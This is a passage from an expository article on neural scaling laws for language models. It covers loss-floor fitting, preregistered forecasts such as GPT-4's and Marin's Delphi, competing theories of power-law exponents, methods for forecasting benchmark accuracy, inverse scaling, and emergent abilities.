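The apparent exponent is the true one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If more than half of the loss is irreducible, a straight-line fit gives an exponent less than half the true one, and the error grows as models improve. The same holds for model size. With the original Chinchilla constants and unlimited data, a line drawn between models with 10 million and 1 billion parameters has an exponent of 0.11, although α is 0.34. Much of the gap between 0.34 and the 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues may therefore come from the choice of formula.

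Barkeshli and colleagues showed the effect on six models from Pythia, an open series in which each model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. It also makes forecasts worse, because a straight line eventually passes below the floor. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page that plots fits for a later stage of training, includes a straight-line fit for comparison and notes that it predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

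### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate. Outsiders cannot reproduce the forecast because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

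The open-source Marin project has since made a forecast that outsiders can examine. In 2026 Will Held and colleagues released Delphi, a series of models whose training compute starts at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the lower budgets they trained models of various sizes, including some with a deliberately poor split between parameters and training tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one with nearly as many parameters as tokens. They fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, a run of 10²³ operations. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that this model has 25 billion parameters and saw 628 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2 percent of the model's final loss and required 300 times less compute than the run.

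An error of 0.2 percent is small even compared with the improvement being forecast. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, a 300-fold increase to 10²³ operations lowers the loss from 2.42 to 2.03. An error of 0.2 percent would be about 0.004, or a hundredth of that drop. But *Hinted Scaling Laws* notes that Delphi has three models with different random seeds at each smaller budget and only one at 10²³, so some of the accuracy may be luck.

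Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The finished model's loss was lower than predicted, which counts against the scaling law as much as an equal miss in the other direction would.

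All of these forecasts assume that training goes normally. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters could predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best curve-fitting program's average error was 62 percent smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the last observed loss. The best language model, which could also read the run's settings and code, had an average error 66 percent smaller than that of the same baseline. No method tested could reliably identify the runs that would fail.

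### Which what-if questions the law answers

The law works best for predicting how loss would change if a developer used a larger model or more text but kept the same recipe. Researchers have made these changes in hundreds of runs, so by the interventionist standard the law explains why one Delphi model has a lower loss than another. But keeping the same recipe means holding many things constant, which for Delphi include a particular optimizer, a fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing, and a rule for adjusting the learning rate as runs get longer.

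The law does not cover new optimizers, and short trials may not show whether a new one is better. In Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison, their new optimizer overtook the old one only about 80 percent of the way through training. Extrapolating from the first half would probably have led to the wrong choice.

Other changes to the recipe may alter the exponents themselves. In preliminary experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues changed the rules that set a network's starting values and learning rates according to its width, and the size exponent rose from about 0.35 to 0.5. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues instead that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, noting that 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to one third, but it expects the coefficients, such as A and B, to change with the architecture and the data. Either way, a developer with a new architecture has to train a new series of small models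 before making a forecast.

A new data mix also requires a new fit, although some findings carry over. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on a different collection of web text and on code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text.

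The formula is also wrong at the extremes. As the amount of training data approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, yet a model that guesses evenly among 50,257 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. The formula also implies that, for a fixed amount of text, a larger model is always better. But a very large model trained repeatedly on a small text can memorize it and get worse at predicting other text. Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated any text, so they could not have observed this.

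Even within its range, the law forecasts only an average. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and tracked the gaps in performance between different kinds of text. They point out that a clean overall trend can hide these gaps. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point about abilities in 2020, when they compared falling loss to the growth of an economy, whose total may rise smoothly without indicating which new technologies are responsible.

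## Why loss follows a power law

None of these forecasts depended on knowing why loss falls as a power law. Under a power law, developers must multiply the data by the same factor each time they want to remove the same share of the reducible loss. If the decline were exponential, they would only need to add the same number of tokens each time. Theorists have derived power laws from several starting points, and they disagree mainly about whether the exponent comes from the text or from the network.

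### Smooth surfaces and ranked skills

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but a few factors, such as the angle and the lighting, account for most of the differences between photographs. The images therefore lie near a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold, inside a space with millions. Suppose a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional surface into about N patches and makes a straight-line approximation on each. The patches are about N^(−1/d) wide. For a smooth curve, the error of a straight-line approximation is proportional to the square of the patch's width, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

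By this formula, the size exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies a manifold of about 53 dimensions, and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 implies about 12. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues developed the idea further in 2021. The idea is less natural for text than for images, because text consists of separate tokens, and Barkeshli and colleagues see no obvious manifold in token sequences.

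Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−z, where z is greater than 1, and each missing skill costs the same amount whenever it comes up. The reducible loss of a model that has learned the first n skills is then the total frequency of all the others:

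L − E ∝ (n+1)^−z + (n+2)^−z + … ≈ n^−(z−1) / (z−1)

If the number of skills the model learns grows in proportion to its number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−(z−1)). If the model instead is limited by data and needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss also follows a power law. The n-th skill appears about D × n^(−z) times in D training tokens, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/z), and the loss falls as D^(−(z−1)/z).

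With z = 1.34, the size exponent is 0.34 and the data exponent is 0.25, close to the original Chinchilla values of 0.34 and 0.28. This simple version always makes the data exponent smaller than the size exponent, but in the corrected Chinchilla fit the data exponent is slightly larger.

The skills also can't just be words, because the derivation needs z to be above 1. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured it at about 0.94 for the words in two collections of text. They analyzed a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. It represents every word by a fixed list of random numbers, and training adjusts only how the model uses the list. If z is above 1, their formula implies that the error falls with the length of the list as a power law with exponent z − 1, as it does for ranked skills. If z is below 1 and the vocabulary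 is very large, a longer list hardly helps until its length is a sizable fraction of the vocabulary. Their predicted curves closely matched experiments on real text, though they measured squared error instead of the usual loss.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from two measurable properties of text, without fitting any constants to the loss curve.

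One property is how quickly words lose their connection with distance. If "doctor" appears in a passage, "patient" becomes more likely a few words later, but the effect is much weaker a hundred words later. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues compiled a table of how much more often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart than chance would produce. The strength of the main pattern in the table falls as n^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

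A finite text also contains coincidences. In a sample of D tokens, they produce noise of about 1/√D, so a model can detect the pattern at distance n only if n^−β is larger than D^(−1/2). That takes about n^(2β) tokens. A model with D tokens can therefore use context up to a horizon of

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much a longer context helps. An ideal predictor that sees only the previous n tokens has a certain loss, called the conditional entropy. As n grows, this loss approaches a floor, and the distance to the floor falls as n^−γ. If a trained model makes good use of everything within its horizon and nothing beyond it, its reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^−γ. Substituting the formula for n* gives

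L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from conditional entropy | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Range of the prediction | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
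| Measured, five smallest data sizes | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, widest range of data sizes | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

On TinyStories, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 (2^1.76) times as much text and removes about 20 percent of the reducible loss. The measured exponent for TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger data sizes, until its range barely overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the horizon approached the longest context their models could process.

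They also checked an intermediate step. The formula implies that the loss curves for different context lengths differ only in scale, and when they rescaled the curves using γ and β, the curves coincided. The agreement was less exact for one type of network on TinyStories, where the curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

The formula's inputs are less independent of neural networks than they appear. Nobody can count every possible context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, but the central estimate for WikiText is based on only three points. The tests were also small, since most networks had about 100 million parameters and the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

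The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon. If it doesn't, the slower rate of learning sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks.

### Exponents from the network

*Neural Scaling Universality*, by Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, traces the exponents instead to the transformer, the standard type of network for language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Liu and Gore argue that the loss has an exponent of 1/3 for training time, 1 for width and 1 for depth, and they derive each one separately. They also argue that changes to the text or the network's design mostly affect the coefficients.

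*Training time.* At its last step, a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a token gets a probability close to 1 only if its score is far above all the others. Text often calls for such confident predictions. Let s stand for the spread of the scores. As s grows, the model's loss comes increasingly from cases in which the top tokens are nearly tied, and the share of such cases shrinks as 1/s. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to 1/s. Training changes s at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s², so learning slows down as the model becomes more confident:

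ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ τ and L − E ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, weighted so that steps with a higher learning rate count more. Halving the reducible loss requires increasing τ eightfold.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented this derivation in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* and tested it on a one-layer network that learned to imitate another. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were fairly even, but as a power law when a few outcomes had most of the probability. In four models from the open Pythia series, Liu and Gore found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37.

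The intermediate steps of the derivation match the Pythia models less well. The spread of the scores at first grew about as fast as predicted, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation is behaviorally faithful throughout training but explanatorily faithful only early on.

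A language model has to represent at least 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, using lists of at most a few thousand numbers. It cannot give each one a separate direction, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the model spreads many directions as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, where m is the model's width, the length of each list. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that the loss from this overlap is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves that loss.

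The experiments used toy networks trained on artificial data with 10,240 features. When the networks represented all the features with overlaps, the exponent relating loss to network width was close to 1 for three very different patterns of feature frequency, and only very uneven frequencies changed it. When the networks represented just the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the theory of ranked skills. In four families of real language models, the average squared overlap in the output layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to width, and the fitted exponent for loss was 0.91 ± 0.04.

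That is good evidence that superposition occurs in the output layer, but weaker evidence that it causes the loss to fall as it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

According to Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a transformer's layers mainly reduce error by averaging. If every layer makes a similar small correction with its own independent error, the squared error of the average falls with depth as one over the number of layers, which is a power law with exponent 1. If the layers instead approximated a smooth process in ever finer steps, the exponent would be 3. Liu and Gore report that the evidence favors 1.

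A transformer's parameter count N is about 12 × width² × depth. At the best shape, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). If training uses each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data D, and the loss falls as D^(−1/3). When compute C is divided well between parameters and data, N and D both grow as the square root of C, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

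The theory also suggests why a network's shape hardly matters. Liu and Gore estimate that, for the Chinchilla data, the best width is about 64 times the depth, but that any ratio between 20 and 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss. This is the kind of explanation Batterman describes, because it shows why a detail is nearly irrelevant.

The formula fits losses from Pythia, Chinchilla and another series called Farseer. Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. Some of the fits are more informative than others. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated the width and depth coefficients and the floor from just six models. In Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so their effects can't be separated using its data.

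Liu and Gore acknowledge that their theory conflicts with the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from text statistics, and suggest that the two theories apply to different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the structure of the data matters. Later, the predictions become more confident and softmax becomes the main influence.

This may be right, but Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted straight lines to total losses without subtracting a floor, which makes exponents too small and could account for part of the gap. The theories also can't both hold indefinitely for the same text, because a model that has read a text once cannot do better than the best model anyone could train on it. If the best achievable reducible loss falls only as D^(−0.185), a single pass can't keep improving as D^(−1/3) forever.

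### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on data without power laws. They built a network of 8,192 nodes by linking random pairs, so that each node had about 13 neighbors. They then generated sequences by starting at a node and repeatedly moving to a random neighbor. No node was much more common than any other, and correlations between nodes in a sequence decayed exponentially with distance. The transformers learned to predict the next node, as a language model predicts the next token.

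The loss still fell as a power law plus a floor, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted better than an exponential curve, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for size and 24 times smaller for data. A power law in the loss therefore does not require one in the data. Networks of nodes that did contain power laws gave similar results.

Simple statistics would lead one to expect a power law, at least for data. If someone predicted the walk by tallying how often each move occurs, the estimated probabilities would be off by about 1/√D. Loss grows with the square of this error, so it would fall as 1/D. The transformers' loss fell more slowly than that. In language models, the small exponent therefore needs explaining more than the existence of a power law does.

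Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on four increasingly realistic texts. In the simplest, each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real web pages. They generated the next two with small language models, and the last was ordinary web text.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
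| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These exponents are not directly comparable with Liu and Gore's one third for model size, which assumes that depth grows along with width. But the last four rows share a vocabulary and training settings, so their exponents can be compared with each other fairly directly. The size exponent falls by half from token pairs to web text, which counts against the idea that data change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore could reply that token pairs fall outside their theory because the next token is too uncertain. The estimated perplexity is about 220 for token pairs and 24 for web text. The three more realistic texts do have similar exponents.

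The random-walk results depended on a careful search for good training settings, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of sizes included. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if researchers could train each size with the best possible method, because small models often fail to learn things they are able to represent.

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is consistent with this experiment but explains little about it. In a random walk, only the current node helps to predict the next one, so a longer horizon is useless. All the improvement comes from better use of the context the model already has, and the theory's main formula assumes that imperfect use of this context accounts for only a minor part of the loss.

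### Experiments that would separate the theories

The most direct test would be to train the same large model on texts with different statistics until its predictions are confident, estimating the loss floor the same way each time. With a thousand times more data, the reducible loss would shrink by a factor of 3.6 at the exponent predicted for TinyStories and 2.6 at the one predicted for WikiText. If the exponent were one third, it would shrink by a factor of 10 on both.

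Training repeatedly on the same text would be another way to test the theories against each other. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the amount of unique text does, provided the text is large and varied enough. Further passes over the same text should then keep lowering the loss. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, further passes cannot extend the horizon, because repeating a text does not remove its chance patterns.

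Researchers could also test the proposed mechanisms by changing them. If softmax causes the one-third law, a model that produces its predictions differently should have a different exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest designs that avoid spreading probability over the whole vocabulary at once. To study superposition, Liu and colleagues varied the overlap between features in their toy networks by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights. Doing the same in a language model of fixed width, and checking whether the loss changes by the predicted amount, would be a much stronger test than finding another matching exponent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends similar tests, in which researchers vary width or feature frequencies and predict the change in loss from the interference.

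### Why the law does not explain abilities

A transformer trained on random walks on a graph learns only which nodes are neighbors, because there is nothing else to learn. Its loss follows a power law nearly as closely as a language model's does. Power-law loss therefore can't explain why a language model can write a working program, since a network with no comparable ability has it too.

The derivations support this argument. Enoch and Dohmatob use random word representations, so a network need not learn any useful representation of its inputs to produce this kind of scaling. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a text by two exponents, so their formula would predict the same curve for meaningless text with the same exponents, provided a transformer learned it as quickly within its horizon.

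One could object that the power law was only ever meant to be part of the explanation. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post about training large models, describes pretraining as learning common, simple patterns first and rarer, more complicated ones later. It compares the model to a telescope, which shows finer detail with a wider aperture or a longer exposure. On this view, language models gain abilities because text contains the products of human reasoning, and a model that keeps improving its predictions eventually has to learn some of that reasoning. Random walks contain no reasoning for even a powerful model to learn.

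Both positions may be correct. The random-walk experiment refutes the claim that the loss follows a power law because the data contains power laws. The post claims only that suitable data is one of five conditions for successful scaling, along with the training objective, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure. Barkeshli and colleagues' own series of texts also shows that data can affect the exponent. But if a model's abilities come from the contents of its training text, the law doesn't explain them and describes only how fast the loss falls as the model learns.

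In the post's examples, a model trained on general web pages learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before serious mathematics. A developer who selects mathematical text can reach the same skill with a much smaller model, and the post attributes much of the recent progress of small models to this kind of selection. Good models often predict advanced mathematics better than a stranger's blog, because a proof follows a structure and the blogger's choice of words may not, so a high loss doesn't mean that a text is intellectually difficult. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be better at mathematics therefore needs to know which texts it will predict better, as well as how far its average loss will fall.

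## Forecasting benchmark accuracy

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each ask for a short Python function, which software then runs to see whether it works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered its predictions before training finished and based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

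OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of a model's pass rates on a set of problems, rather than the usual score. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average logarithm approached zero as a power law in compute. Using logarithms makes early progress easier to see. When the pass rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the usual score hardly changes, but the logarithm changes by as much as it would if the rate rose from 10 percent to 100 percent.

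A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only for problems that even small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Developers can therefore sometimes forecast how an ability will grow when small models already have a little of it. The method gave no forecast for the 15 omitted problems, which are closer to what a safety team would want to know about.

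### Tasks that get worse with scale

On another test, the trend among smaller models wrongly predicted how larger ones would do. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads ten answered questions about bets and then judges a new one. For example, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model must say whether he made the right decision. The answer is no, because the bet loses about $47 on average. But in all ten examples, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could also answer them by looking only at the outcome.

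McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, reported that on a task that involved judging bets after seeing examples, models started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² operations of training compute. They suggest that small models could neither judge the bets nor detect the pattern in the examples, while larger ones detected the pattern and followed it to the wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the prompts and scores, without looking inside the models. GPT-4 later did well on the task. A forecaster who had seen only the smallest models' results would have expected no change, and one who had also seen the decline would have expected it to continue.

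Hindsight Neglect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 entries, awarded 11 prizes and proposed four causes. Larger models may repeat memorized text instead of following the prompt, imitate bad patterns in their training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one or, as in Hindsight Neglect, infer the wrong rule from correct examples. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 winning tasks improved again in still larger models. The opposite happened on a task about resisting instructions inserted into a prompt, where performance first improved with scale and then declined.

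Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones, still occurs. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model for images and text beat a larger one. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap vanished, but the smaller model still did clearly better in 96 cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger language models did worse on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some such problems would appear by chance, though the pattern recurred in several model families. A steadily rising overall benchmark score can hide these problems. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also presents tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

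### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual way to forecast a score has two steps. Forecasters first predict the loss from compute. They then use existing models to fit a curve that converts loss into accuracy, often an S-shaped one:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is.

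Even if the curve is right, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted accuracy. Suppose that accuracy can range from 0 to 100 percent and that k is 20, so accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent as the loss falls by 0.22. For a model with a loss of 2 near the middle of this rise, predicting a loss that is 0.02 (1 percent) too high makes the predicted accuracy about 10 points too low.

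The curve from loss to accuracy may also be wrong, because models that score near zero provide almost no information about where the rise begins or how steep it is. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tried the two-step method on the Delphi models, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. With both curves fitted only to the smaller models, the method predicted scores near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Will Held and colleagues had avoided this problem by adding outside models that were already good at GSM8K. This produced a good accuracy curve, but the largest Delphi model was near the curve's steepest point, so small errors in the loss still led to large errors in accuracy when the fit used only the smallest Delphi models. A developer training the world's strongest model would also have no better outside models to add.

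*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a further source of error in forecasting multiple-choice scores, which is the probability that models give to the wrong options. If a model gives one wrong option more probability than the correct one, the score stays flat even as the loss falls.

### How many tasks scale predictably

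*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39 percent), performance followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to extrapolate or jumped suddenly.

The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models, and no choice is obviously best. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models did better when the models were matched by loss on C4's web text, but the C4 models did better when they were matched by loss on computer code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so its models reach a low loss on code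 without being any better at conversation.

Whether a task shows a predictable trend also depends on how the study is set up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed different trends in it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in the first study but improved smoothly in the second, which offered more answer choices and differed in other ways. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns current practice and that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

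Krajewski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in December 2025, got better results by skipping the loss and fitting accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. This power law produces an S-shaped curve. If the exponent α is 0.3, for example, multiplying compute by ten halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A model that scored 1 percent would then score 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent with successive tenfold increases, so the gains would first grow and then shrink.

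The direct law was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a side-by-side comparison, two versions of the two-step method had errors about three times as large as the direct law's, although they often fitted the smaller models well.

Several differences help explain why these results are so much more favorable. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, while Lourie and colleagues compared different training collections and studies. For the extrapolation, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat part of the curve. Because their formula is S-shaped, it can fit some tasks that Lourie and colleagues would classify as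 sudden jumps. Their extrapolation was also short compared with OpenAI's thousandfold one.

The direct law depends on the training data too. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, scores on coding and math stayed at chance. An interventionist could therefore accept the explanation "accuracy rose because compute rose" only for a given data mix. Krajewski and colleagues say that they have no mechanistic account of their formula, and that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Below that threshold, a forecaster needs some other sign that the models are improving.

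### Giving small models hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* makes the test easier by showing the model part of a solution. A model that can't solve a math problem on its own may be able to finish it with this help. How often it succeeds, and how much help it needs, can distinguish two models that would both score zero without help.

1. Researchers collect a correct solution to every problem and remove the final answer.
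2. They test each small model at many hint levels, H, from no hint to the complete solution. They either show the first part of the solution or show all of it with some words hidden. On GSM8K, the Delphi models with less than 10²² operations of training compute score only 0.5 to 2 percent without a hint. With half the words visible, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scores more than 7 percent.
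3. They fit one formula to all these scores. It is an S-shaped curve in the sum β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, with a minimum and a maximum score that are also fitted.
4. They set H to zero and C to the size of the large model, and read off the forecast.

The sum in the third step means that a given amount of hint always substitutes for the same multiple of compute. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, for instance, a complete hint would be worth three units of C, or a thousandfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10²⁰ operations would do as well with the hint as one trained with 10²³ operations would without it. The small models' hinted scores would then show part of the curve that the large model will follow without hints.

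The median error was 4.3 points across the Delphi models and several families of commercial-style chat models, tested on GSM8K and two harder tests. A standard law fitted to scores obtained without hints had a median error of 21 points. One forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Based on Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the forecast was within 3 points of the 10²³ model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9 percent.

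A standard law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. In one of the paper's illustrations, the standard law's forecast is too high, but that fit uses only the three smallest models, the largest of which had 5,600 times less compute than the target. Both errors arise because many very different S-shaped curves pass close to a row of scores near zero, so small chance variations in those scores determine whether the forecast is too high or too low. For one chat model family, the standard law fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100 percent on a competition math test where the true score was 12 percent. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

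These forecasts are less impressive than the registered ones for GPT-4's coding and Delphi's loss, because the large models already existed and the researchers were testing a new method on them. The best GSM8K results also required a stronger model to give the hints, and three training runs at each smaller compute budget. With only one run per budget, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Two kinds of hints use only a written solution and don't require a stronger model. On Delphi, one kind gave forecasts that were too low and the other gave forecasts that were too high, and much of their success came from averaging the two.

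A hint helps forecast accuracy only if its effect depends on what a model can already do. In one simulation, the hint replaced a model's answer with the correct one some of the time. All models that scored zero without help then had identical curves, so the hint added no information. The method goes a little further than an ordinary scaling law because it provides evidence that small models have part of the ability before their scores show it. It doesn't identify which part, or what inside the model produces it.

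Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetuned small models on examples of a task and found that accuracy began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models. More examples raised that loss further. By extrapolating back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they predicted the loss at which models without finetuning would start to improve. Their predictions were within 0.1 of the actual loss on four benchmarks, and in some cases they worked for models with up to four times more compute. An error of 0.1 can matter at that range, because lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about five times as much compute in the refitted Chinchilla formula.

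### Forecasting from the records of other models

Developers can also make forecasts using models that other people trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of models that were trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. On difficult math, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected, so better methods were raising the scores achievable with a given amount of compute. The models differ in many ways besides compute, so the boundary is more useful for planning than for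 predicting what would happen if one developer changed only compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts accuracy with a small neural network instead of a formula. The network has 19.5 million parameters and was trained on the histories of 144 training runs, each scored repeatedly on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the accuracies from the first 20 percent of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens, and predicts the later accuracies. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula that converts loss into accuracy. It also did better than the formula on tasks absent from its training data and on a model that was not a standard transformer.

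The formula had one advantage in the comparison, since the researchers gave the true later loss only to the formula. But only the network received each run's own early scores. About 90 percent of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that used only those scores. Because this changed both the method and the information, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from abandoning the formula. Adding the token probabilities produced the other 10 percent, while adding only their average gave no benefit, so the average loss seems to discard some information about what a model can do.

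The network is the better tool for a developer deciding whether to continue a run, because it correctly predicted which of two runs would score higher 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the formula. It is less useful for explaining why one run will score higher. The formula is based on a simple claim, that accuracy depends on loss and rises along one curve, and its failures show where that claim is false. What determines the network's predictions is spread over millions of parameters, so its users have a second model to explain. The researchers suggest that studying which patterns the network relies on could lead to better formulas, but they leave that to future work.

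## Sudden jumps in ability

Scores that stay near zero as models grow and then shoot up are the hardest to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases and called them emergent abilities. They inferred that nobody could have predicted these jumps by simply extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

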